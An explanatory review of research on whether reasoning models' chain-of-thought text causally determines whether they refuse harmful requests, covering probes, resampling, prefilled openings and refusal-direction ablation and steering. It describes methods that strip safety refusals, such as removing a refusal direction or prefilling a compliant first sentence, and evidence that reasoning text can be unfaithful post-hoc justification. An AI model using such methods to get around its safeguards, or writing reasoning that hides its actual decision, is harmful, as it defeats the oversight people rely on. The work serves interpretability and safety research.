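# Whether a language model's own reasoning text changes what it does next, including whether it refuses

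## How reasoning text enters a model's later computation

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before it answers. Researchers also call this reasoning text the chain of thought. It can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and in many products the user never sees it.

Researchers disagree about what the reasoning text does. Some think the model works out its answer in the text, so a different text would have led to a different answer. Others think the model has settled on the answer before it writes the first word and the text only justifies it, which they call post-hoc reasoning. A third view is that the text shapes the answer but leaves out the causes that shaped the text. Refusal of harmful requests is a convenient test case because the outcome is close to a yes or no, and the reasoning text often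 contains a verdict, such as "this is harmful" or "this is forbidden", that researchers can compare with what the model does next.

### One token at a time

At every step a language model takes in all the text in front of it and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{prompt},\ \text{text so far})$$

The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls this procedure ancestral sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws an unlikely token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token.

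The same formula applies to the reasoning text and the answer. A reasoning model writes its reasoning between special markers before it writes the answer, so when it starts the answer, the "text so far" includes all of the reasoning.

The model computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers, at each layer for each token position. The software stores vectors derived from these states, called "keys" and "values", so that the model can use them at later positions without recomputing them. Each stored entry depends only on the tokens up to its own position, as *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) concludes that, for a fixed model, the tokens fully determine the stored vectors, so any randomness in the vectors comes from the tokens.

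Suppose a model receives the same request twice, refuses once and complies once. Its stored vectors were identical in both runs when it had read the last token of the prompt, so the runs can have diverged only where the software drew different tokens. The one small exception is rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the load on a server changes how many requests it processes together, which changes the rounding of the arithmetic, so outputs can vary even at temperature 0. This noise comes from outside the model and does not reflect any judgment about the request.

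The architecture conditions a model's later computation on its reasoning text, but it doesn't determine how much the text affects the answer. The vectors stored for the prompt stay available while the model writes its answer, so the prompt can influence the answer without going through the reasoning. A model could give the same answers after a thousand words of reasoning, whatever those words were. The architecture also doesn't determine which properties of the text affect the answer. These might include its meaning, a phrase in the opening sentence, or just the extra computation that a longer text allows.

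The stored vectors hold no information beyond the tokens, in the sense that anyone with the model and the tokens could recompute them. Inspecting them can still reveal something that a human reader of the same tokens would miss, such as that a refusal is now very likely.

### Influence, meaning and honesty

Suppose a user asks a model how to open a locked car without the key. The model usually refuses in runs where it writes that the user may be planning a theft, and usually explains how in runs where it writes that the user has probably left the keys inside. This raises three separate questions, and people often cite experiments that answer one of them as if they had answered another.

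*Does the outcome depend on the text?* This is the question of causal influence: whether the outcome changes when the text changes and the prompt stays fixed. The overall chance of refusal is an average over all the texts the model might write:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{text}} p(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) \; P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{text})$$

Suppose the model writes the "theft" text half the time and the "keys" text half the time. If it refuses nine times in ten after "theft" and one time in ten after "keys", its overall refusal rate is 50%. The overall rate is also 50% if it refuses five times in ten after either text, but in that case which text it writes has no effect on how often it refuses. Measuring the text's effect therefore requires holding each text fixed and sampling several answers from it.

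Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open models on 1,946 prompts. For each prompt they generated five reasoning texts, and for each text five answers. They compared how much the answers to a prompt varied across all five texts with how much they varied within a single text. In all four models, the answers varied substantially less when the text was fixed. A small drop is expected because five answers vary less on average than twenty-five, but that can't explain the prompts on which variation fell from near its maximum to almost nothing. The prompt leaves the model in the same state every time, so sampling a text works like random assignment in a trial, and the difference in outcomes is an effect of the text. This comparison measures the effect of the text as a whole, though, and the opening sentence may have determined both the rest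 of the text and the answer.

Reasoning text can strongly influence a model's answer for reasons that have little to do with what the text means. Yamaguchi and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The prompt asked how to commit identity theft and use stolen credit cards. Over fifteen completions for each opening, the answers averaged 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1 when the reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and 0.00 when it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft".

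Either wording or meaning could explain this result. Both sentences name the same crime, but the compliant one reads like a person's own curiosity, while the other records that somebody has made a request, which could reasonably bear on whether to help. A first-person opening isn't enough to produce compliance, since another opening that began "I'm trying to figure out" but went on to talk about educating someone scored only 0.18. Separating the two explanations properly would take many paraphrases that keep the meaning fixed and many near-copies that change it.

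Reasoning text is faithful to the extent that it includes the factors that produced the answer. Text can influence the answer without being faithful, and vice versa.

Reasoning text can cause a refusal and still be unfaithful. Suppose the user with the locked car mentions the neighbourhood, and its name makes the model more likely to write about theft. The reasoning text states only that opening cars without keys is usually a crime. If we replace it with the "keys" text, the model helps, so the original text did cause the refusal. But the model would also have helped if the user hadn't mentioned the neighbourhood, and nobody could learn that from the reasoning.

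Suppose someone asks a model for a nerve agent recipe. The model writes that this is a request for a chemical weapon and that it must decline, and then it declines. The text is faithful, since the content of the request is why the model refuses. But the request alone is enough to cause the refusal, so the model would still refuse if the text were deleted or replaced with a remark about the weather. Some of the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues tried look like this, with a refusal every time whatever the model's reasoning, particularly in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, open models from Alibaba and OpenAI. However, they point out that a model that makes its decision in the text and reaches the same verdict every time would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two cases requires changing the text.

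### What counts as a refusal

These experiments measure refusal in the model's final answer. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This misses refusals in unusual words, wrongly flags answers that apologise and then help, and counts gibberish as compliance. Many researchers therefore use a second model as the judge. StrongREJECT, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used, combines a yes-or-no judgement of refusal with ratings of how specific and convincing the answer is, and produces a score from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full, useful compliance). An average of 0.5 can mean that the model refuses half the time or that it always gives vague, partial help, so the spread of the scores matters as much as the mean.

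The StrongREJECT judge sees the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning text, so the words "I must refuse" in the reasoning can't count as a refusal. It also means that a model could spell out dangerous instructions in its reasoning, decline in its answer, and still get the best possible score of 0. This is plausible, since OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) warns developers that the raw reasoning of its open models may contain harmful content and should not be shown to users.

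### The refusal direction in models without reasoning text

A chat model that writes no reasoning has to settle whether to refuse by the time it starts its answer, since its first words are already "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure". That makes the mechanism easier to find. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded hidden states at the end of harmful prompts and of harmless ones, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a vector $r$, the "refusal direction". With $r$ scaled to length 1, there are two things one can do to a hidden state $x$:

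$$\text{remove: } x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r \qquad\qquad \text{add: } x' = x + \alpha r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. When they removed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

In later work, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, including requests for help with crime, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably (typical cosine similarities were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical), but adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including benign ones, and the refusals differed mainly in style. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused roughly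 30–50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction in a model's hidden states for harmfulness and another for refusal, and could manipulate them separately. Under some jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training), the hidden states still represented the request as harmful while the model complied. If recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, a model might write "this is harmful", accurately reflecting its hidden states, without triggering a refusal.

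In a reasoning model, the decision could happen at more points: at the end of the prompt, anywhere in the reasoning text, or at the switch from the reasoning to the answer.

### Ways of intervening

Several methods alter the reasoning text directly. In truncation, the researcher cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer matches the one it gives after the full reasoning, the model didn't need the rest of the text to reach it. In resampling, the researcher keeps the reasoning up to a chosen point (the prefix) and has the model write the rest again many times. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this after each successive sentence, with ten completions per prefix, to see where the outcome became fixed.

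Prefilling means placing text in the model's turn, as if the model had written it, and letting the model continue. The identity theft openings above are an example. Those sentences came from the model's own earlier runs, so they were on-policy, meaning the model could plausibly have written them at that point. A researcher can also insert off-policy text, which the model would not have written there, but the model may react to that text differently than it would to its own.

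Other methods work on the model's hidden states. Researchers can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict some property from these states, such as whether the model is about to refuse. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can steer the model by adding or removing a vector in the hidden states during generation and checking whether the behaviour changes, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly use them on models with downloadable weights.

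### How long the reasoning text lasts

Reasoning from one reply can also affect later replies if the software keeps it in the model's input, but developers differ on whether to keep it.

Some systems drop a model's reasoning before later turns. For gpt-oss, the open model family that includes GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI tells developers to discard the reasoning once the model has given its final answer. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a similar rule for the company's V4 models, which ignore reasoning from an earlier turn unless the model called a tool, such as a search or a piece of code, in that turn. Once dropped, reasoning can affect later turns only through the answer it helped produce, such as a refusal, which stays in the conversation.

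Newer commercial models tend to keep reasoning from earlier turns. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the Claude models that do so by default include Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and all Fable and Mythos models; older Opus and Sonnet models remove it. OpenAI made the same switch with GPT-5.6, and its *Using GPT-6* lists the feature as available in that family too. From Gemini 3.5 Flash onward, according to Google's *Thought Signatures*, the model uses its reasoning from all previous turns if the application sends back the encrypted records of it. All these systems also keep reasoning between tool calls within a turn, which can be a long stretch of work for an agent.

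A model can't always use earlier reasoning, even when it is kept in the conversation. OpenAI's models can't use reasoning from a different model family, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that changing an earlier part of the conversation can invalidate the reasoning after it. According to the same page, when a Claude model refuses and the application passes the conversation to a permitted fallback model, the fallback answers without seeing the refusing model's reasoning, including any statement that the request is forbidden.

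## The case that the reasoning text helps decide whether to refuse

On this view, the prompt often doesn't settle whether a reasoning model will refuse or comply, and the text the model then writes decides it. If sampling had produced a different text, the answer might have been different too. The view requires only that the text influence the answer, so the text doesn't have to be faithful or contain good arguments.

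Two studies of open models provide most of the evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's answers disappears once the reasoning text is fixed, then looked for the sentence at which the outcome settles. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered a model's hidden states towards compliance and compared the results when they kept the model's original reasoning text, removed it, or let the model write new text.

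### How much of the variation the text explains

With five texts per prompt and five answers per text, Yamaguchi and colleagues had 25 scores for each prompt, each between 0 (refusal) and 1 (full compliance). They calculated two standard deviations from them:

$$\sigma_{\text{prompt}} = \text{SD of all 25 scores}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{text}} = \text{average over the 5 texts of the SD within each text}$$

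They illustrate the idea with a prompt that has only two reasoning texts. Every answer after the first text scores 1, and every answer after the second scores 0. When the answers are pooled, the mean is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Among the answers that follow the same text, the standard deviation is 0, so the text accounts for all of the variation. If the model had instead complied half the time after each text, the pooled and within-text standard deviations would both be about 0.5.

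For this comparison they added 500 borderline prompts to the original 1,946, because some models, GPT-OSS-20B above all, refused so many of the originals that there was little variation to explain. These are the averages over all the prompts:

| Model | SD with the prompt fixed | SD with the text also fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
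| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The first two models are *distilled*, meaning that DeepSeek trained smaller existing models to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1. Holding the reasoning text fixed roughly halved the variation in both models and removed more than nine-tenths of it in GPT-OSS-20B.

Part of this drop comes from having only five scores per text. On a prompt that splits evenly between refusal and compliance, the smaller sample lowers the expected standard deviation only from about 0.49 to about 0.43. But on a prompt where the model does something unusual once in thirty or forty runs, the smaller sample can halve the expected standard deviation, since most groups of five won't include the unusual response. So the halved averages in the distilled models are weak evidence by themselves, but the drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for sample size to explain.

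The results for individual prompts are more convincing. For a prompt requesting a fake news story that would cause panic, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten answers from each of the distilled Llama model's five reasoning texts. Two texts led to refusal all ten times, two led to full compliance all ten times, and the fifth averaged 0.97. If the text made no difference, the fifty answers would almost never group so consistently by text.

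GPT-OSS-20B produced similar splits, but on milder requests. One request asked which phrases or actions might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. Two of the model's reasoning texts always led to a full answer, and three always led to a refusal. Another request asked for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned, and again two texts led to compliance and three to refusal. A thoughtful person might hesitate over requests like these, so it is plausible that the model's decision depends on which considerations come up as it writes.

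The figure of 0.003 also shows that GPT-OSS-20B's answer is almost certain by the time its reasoning ends, so very little is decided at the switch from reasoning to answer. In the distilled models, considerable variation remains after the reasoning is complete. Some of it is probably in how specific or convincing the answers are, since the score measures those qualities as well as refusal.

However, the 0.045 in the same row shows that this model's outcome varied on only a small minority of prompts, so the text could rarely make a visible difference.

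### Where in the text the outcome settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled after each sentence of the reasoning text to find where the outcome settles. They used high-variance prompts, on which the same model refused after some texts and complied after others. They show results for three of these prompts in the distilled Llama model and three in GPT-OSS-20B. If the average score is near 0.5 after the third sentence and near 0 after the fourth, the fourth sentence has moved the model to refusal.

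In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. Nearly all completions that started from that sentence ended the same way, and adding more of the original text changed little. In GPT-OSS-20B, the odds shifted more gradually on average, over many sentences.

The curves are approximate because each point is based on only ten completions. A model that refuses ten times out of ten could still have a true refusal rate of about 75%. The sample also includes only prompts where different texts had already led to different outcomes. On other prompts, the request alone may determine whether the model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) would fit with this, since it found that probes can often predict refusal before the model has written any reasoning.

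Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether early sentences that predict the outcome also influence it, or only reflect a decision the model had already made. They prefilled the distilled Llama model's reasoning with opening sentences they had chosen, as with the identity theft openings described earlier, so the sentences couldn't reflect the model's earlier state. Outcomes for the same prompt still differed depending on the opening, sometimes completely.

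Yamaguchi and colleagues report five more prompts, on fraud, a hoax website, insults aimed at a classmate, a political smear and an attack on the environment. The openings fall roughly into two groups. In some, the writer notes that a user has asked for something, and in others, the writer treats the task as its own problem. Both kinds usually name the same harmful act.

Seven openings stated that someone was asking for the harmful thing, and each averaged a score of 0.00. The openings that took up the task directly averaged between 0.32 and 0.99. A few mentioned another person but resolved to help them, and these scored between 0.00 and 0.39. So in this model, noting that a user had made a request almost guaranteed a refusal, while leaving the user out only made compliance more likely. Small changes in wording mattered too. Two openings for the fraud prompt differed by only a few words and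 averaged 0.86 and 0.48.

A possible explanation is that the model's safety training is tied to the situation of an assistant responding to a user, so only an opening that describes this situation reliably triggers that training. These openings still don't separate the effect of meaning from that of wording.

The same pattern appeared in a second model. When Yamaguchi and colleagues prefilled the same sentences into the distilled Qwen model, the seven openings that recorded a request averaged between 0.00 and 0.07, and those that took up the task averaged between 0.51 and 1.00. The Qwen and Llama models have different bases, but both were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that both picked up the pattern from it. They didn't test DeepSeek-R1 itself, or try openings from the Qwen model on the Llama one.

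If a single sentence can settle the outcome, the reasoning text clearly has an influence, but it's hard to call that deliberation. The rest of the distilled Llama model's reasoning may discuss the law, the user's motives and the possible harm, and still make little difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation could be responsible, because a model trained to copy finished reasoning might learn what deliberation looks like without learning to use it. GPT-OSS-20B would be the contrasting case, since OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results). But it is also more than twice as large and comes from a different company with its own safety training, so this comparison can't show which difference matters.

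### Putting the same opening in front of every request

In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence from the same two distilled models. They wanted to make the models safer. In a version of their method that needs no training, they start the reasoning with a fixed eight-token phrase, "Let's think about safety first", and let the model continue.

On the StrongREJECT prompts, this lowered the harmfulness score from 37.3 to 9.8 in the Llama model and from 49.2 to 14.8 in the Qwen model. Scores also fell in three other models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The phrase only introduces a topic, without naming a harm or telling the model to refuse, and the model writes the rest.

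Jeung and colleagues also tried a similar sentence at the end of the reasoning. Harmfulness was 18.1 points higher in the Llama model than with the phrase at the start, and 30.4 points higher in the Qwen model, which works out to a Qwen score of about 45, barely below its score with no safety phrase. The response may already have been settled by the end of the reasoning, or the phrase may work by changing the reasoning that follows it. Under either explanation, the rest of the reasoning matters. The two phrases weren't identical, though, which may account for some of the gap.

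*SafeKey* (2025) places the turning point slightly later. It reports that distilled models usually begin by restating the user's request, and that the first sentence after this restatement tends to indicate how the rest will go. For example, a remark that the request is concerning usually leads into reasoning about safety. This correlation comes from a small sample, checked by hand, of 30 responses from the distilled Llama model and 30 from a version with extra safety training. It also had exceptions, since the model without that training sometimes began by considering safety and answered the harmful question anyway.

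Reasoning text can make a model less likely to refuse. When Jeung and colleagues closed the reasoning section immediately, forcing the model to answer without reasoning, the StrongREJECT score fell to 0.4 in the Llama model and 0.0 in the Qwen model. Both models refused almost everything. They complied far more often with their ordinary reasoning, so the text caused much of the harmful compliance in these models. This supports the view that reasoning text helps decide whether a model refuses, but it undermines the hope that models will use their reasoning to notice danger.

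### Removing the refusal direction from reasoning models

If reasoning text helps determine whether a model refuses, a single refusal direction should control refusal less cleanly in a reasoning model than in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied. Removing the direction from those chat models did little damage to their other abilities.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for such a direction in their four reasoning models by comparing hidden states from cases of consistent refusal with those from cases of consistent compliance. They made this comparison both at the end of the prompt and across the whole reasoning text, which gave them two candidate directions per model. The two directions were rather different, which suggests that refusal in these models depends on more than one direction.

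They then removed one direction at a time and tested each model on 24 prompts that all four normally refused. Removing either direction increased compliance in every model:

| Model | Average score after removing the end-of-prompt direction | Average score after removing the reasoning-text direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
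| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The distilled Llama model fits the view well. The direction taken from its reasoning text had about three times the effect of the one taken from the end of the prompt, as one might expect if refusal develops while the model writes. In each of the other three models, the end-of-prompt direction worked slightly better, although with 24 prompts the differences are too small to mean much.

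Removing a direction also had more side effects than in chat models. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning mostly got worse, typically by 5–30% of their original value. Some runs fell into endless loops or gibberish. With the end-of-prompt direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish about 40% of its reasoning texts, which Yamaguchi and colleagues scored as 0. The model complied in nearly all the runs it finished, so the 0.56 in the table combines compliance with failures to finish.

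These results don't separate the effect of the reasoning text from the effect of the hidden states. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the direction at every position in both the reasoning and the answer, and the models then wrote different reasoning. The change in hidden states may have altered the answer directly or by altering the text.

### Separating the text from the hidden states

Yang and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two routes. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful prompts that it normally refuses, steered its hidden states away from refusal, and varied the reasoning text in its context when it answered.

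| Reasoning text the model had when it answered | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Its original text | No | 0% |
| Its original text | Yes | 39% or 43% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| A new text, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| A new text, written under steering | No | 48% |

The two figures in the second row come from two versions of the test, one that steered at the end of the user's instruction and one that steered at the end of the reasoning.

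The second row measures steering's direct effect on the answer. The reasoning text stayed the same, so any change in the answer had to come from the change in hidden states. Steering reversed about two in five refusals. In the rest, the model still refused with its original reasoning in context.

Without that reasoning, the same kind of steering reversed 70% of the refusals. The difference of about 30 points is well beyond what chance would produce with 100 prompts, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the text actively reinforces refusal. Jeung and colleagues found that the same model refused almost everything when they closed its reasoning immediately, which counts against the possibility that a reasoning model complies more often without reasoning because the situation is unfamiliar. Steering at the end of the reasoning, right before the answer, was about as effective as steering at the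 end of the instruction. This suggests that the distance a long text puts between the steered position and the answer did not weaken the steering.

The fourth row combines both routes. With steering on throughout, the model wrote new reasoning and then answered, and it complied 94% of the time.

The last row is the most direct evidence that the words themselves matter. Yang and colleagues kept the new reasoning text, turned the steering off, and had the model answer. The prompt and the model's weights were the same as in the baseline, so only the words of the reasoning differed. Since the tokens determine everything the model stores about earlier text, the steering could only have affected the answer through those words. Compliance still rose from 0% to 48%.

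The text's influence was limited, because the model still refused about half the time after reasoning that a compliance-steered model had written. The prompt evidently still mattered. Neither the direct route (39%) nor the text (48%) explains the 94% alone, and even if they had worked on entirely different prompts, they would add up to only 87%. Some prompts may need both before the model complies, although the seven-point gap could also be chance.

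The experiment covers one model with 8 billion parameters. A classifier decided which answers were refusals, and Yang and colleagues found it was right 86% of the time, so small differences between the rows mean little. The replacement text was also probably off-policy, because steering helped produce it.

Yang and colleagues swapped whole texts and didn't test which sentences mattered. The openings of the new texts alone may have produced compliance, since Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the outcome often depends on the first sentence in the same distilled Llama model. Replacing only the first sentence and comparing the result with the 48% would show whether they did.

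Neither study included a leading commercial model, and much of the detailed evidence comes from this one small distilled model. Some evidence suggests that the reasoning text matters in larger models too. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* describes refusal in GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, as an interaction between an early signal of harmfulness and the reasoning the model writes.

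## The case that the decision precedes the reasoning text

By the time a reasoning model has written one token of reasoning, its hidden states usually predict whether it will refuse. Some researchers conclude that the text mostly justifies a decision the model has already made. They claim that in most cases, though not necessarily all, a different text would have led to the same answer.

For refusal, Ri and colleagues make the most detailed case. They tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and Olmo-3-7B-Think from the Allen Institute for AI. The models answered 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 benign prompts (6,750 in some tests) that resemble harmful ones. Easier sets of harmful prompts would have been less useful because some of the models refuse nearly everything in them. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers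 labeled it one.

### Predicting refusal from the first token

For each prompt, the model wrote one reasoning text and one answer. Ri and colleagues recorded the last-layer hidden state at the first reasoning token and trained a linear probe to predict from that state whether the answer would be a refusal. They tested the probe only on prompts held out from training.

Their main score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen run that ended in refusal higher than a randomly chosen run that ended in compliance. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95 across the four models. When it had to label each run as a refusal or a compliance, it was right 76–88% of the time, with the two outcomes weighted equally. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.97 when harmful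 and benign prompts were pooled, but the probe can raise that score just by telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

Ri and colleagues trained a second probe on the first word alone to check whether that word revealed the outcome. This probe scored 0.50 for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, 0.52 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. The hidden state at the same position predicted the outcome well, even though the word itself was almost no help in predicting it.

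They also trained probes at 20 positions between the start of the user's request and the end of the input. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction of chat models at about the same point.

The signal doesn't stay equally strong once the model starts writing. To track it, Ri and colleagues compared the average hidden state of runs that ended in refusal, $\mu_R$, with that of runs that ended in compliance, $\mu_C$, at each position $t$ in the reasoning:

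$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\text{variance within the two groups at } t}$$

This ratio was high at the first token, fell in the middle of the text and rose again at the end. Five more models, including the distilled Llama model, showed the same dip. The dip might mean that the outcome temporarily becomes less certain. It might also arise because hidden states in the middle reflect what the model is writing about at that point, which differs from text to text and increases the variance within each group.

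A probe can predict an answer without detecting a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. Accuracy at predicting the final answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it to 86% one token before. In these puzzles, a successful probe was mostly detecting the next few words.

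The result doesn't hold everywhere. On multiple-choice exam questions, Han and colleagues could predict Qwen3-8B's final answer with accuracy well above chance before it had mentioned any option, and more reliably than they could predict the option it was about to mention. Still, their warning applies to refusal. The word-only probe rules out the first word as the source of the signal, but the hidden state could encode the rest of the opening sentence, which often determines the outcome in the distilled models, so finding out whether the text matters requires testing the text itself.

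### Testing what the text adds

In the first such test, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning texts per prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If $q$ is the share of those eight answers that refuse, the *continuation variance* is the average of

$$4q(1-q)$$

over all the prefixes. The expression is 0 when the eight answers agree and 1 when they split four and four. Eight flips of a fair coin often split unevenly, so a model that chose at random would average slightly less than 1:

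$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8}\right) = 0.875$$

With 20% of the text fixed, the continuation variance was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the prefix grew. An average of 0.2 would result if each prefix led to one outcome about 94% of the time, or if 23% of the prefixes still left both outcomes equally likely and the rest fully determined the outcome.

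So the last four-fifths of the text rarely changes the outcome. The test can't show what happened in the first fifth, because it only compares answers that share a prefix. The variance would be equally low whether the prompt or the first few sentences had settled the outcome. Ri and colleagues describe the reasoning as completing a prefix rather than adjusting it, which fits both possibilities.

Their second test removed the reasoning altogether. They sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, and labelled the prompt by the majority in each set. Depending on the model and the kind of prompt, 70–97% of prompts had the same label with and without reasoning.

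When reasoning did change whether a model complied, it did not seem to improve the model's judgment. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and benign requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones. Making the models reason past their usual stopping point changed little.

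*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) extends the comparison to two closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, alongside Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Turning reasoning on changed the rate at which each model declined in its own voice by at most 1.5 percentage points. Overall rates can hide opposite changes on individual prompts, so this is weaker evidence than the prompt-by-prompt comparison. In Qwen3-32B, the reasons given for refusing changed more than the rate. Refusals without explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and refusals on ethical grounds rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. This would fit with the text justifying a decision already made, but the pattern didn't hold across the other models.

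The distilled models that Jeung and colleagues tested behave differently, since they refused almost every harmful request without reasoning. Even where the label stays the same, the reasoning text may have contributed to the decision, since a model can reason its way to the same verdict it would have given without reasoning.

### When the text changes sides

The third test uses the passages that read most like deliberation. Suppose a model plans an answer for several sentences and then writes that the information could help a stalker, so that the text switches from leaning towards compliance to leaning towards refusal. If the model is deliberating, the switch should make refusal more likely.

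Ri and colleagues sampled four reasoning texts for each of 500 prompts. Three commercial language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the texts, depending on the model, changed stance at least once. For each change, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from the text as it stood before the change and 100 from the text after it.

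They call an outcome *locked* if at least 95 of the first 100 answers already went the same way. In each of the four models, 73–77% of the changes came when the outcome was locked. Most changes also had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate:

| Model | Changes of stance per text | Changes with a significant effect, per text | Share with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
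| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

The models whose reasoning texts change sides most often are also those in which a change is least likely to affect the answer. Qwen3-8B changes sides nearly four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, but a similarly small number of its changes affect the answer.

These shares probably understate the text's effect somewhat. With 100 answers on each side, the comparison would usually miss a move from 50% to 60%. The labels are also imperfect, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences in a check. A mislabelled sentence can create a false change of stance, which would have no effect. But neither problem explains why about three-quarters of the changes of stance came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

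When a change had a significant effect, it moved the refusal rate in the direction the text suggested 87–98% of the time. In these four models, turning from planning an answer to writing that a request is harmful sometimes makes the model more likely to refuse, but usually does not.

### Early commitment on other tasks

An answer is easier to follow as it forms on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few options. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, in three ways. They trained a probe to read the answer from the combined hidden states up to a given point, they cut the text at that point and made the model answer, and they had another language model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer. If the first two methods reveal the answer long before the judging model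 can find it in the text, the model is writing as though undecided when it could already have answered.

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 texts by DeepSeek-R1. One of the questions asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90%.

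The results differed on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests the model was working out the answer as it wrote. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the rates at which the probe and the reader of the text improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some early commitment remained on the hard questions.

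At the start of the reasoning on MMLU, the probe generally predicted the answer more accurately in larger DeepSeek-R1 models than in smaller ones. A likely reason is that larger models can answer more of the questions without reasoning.

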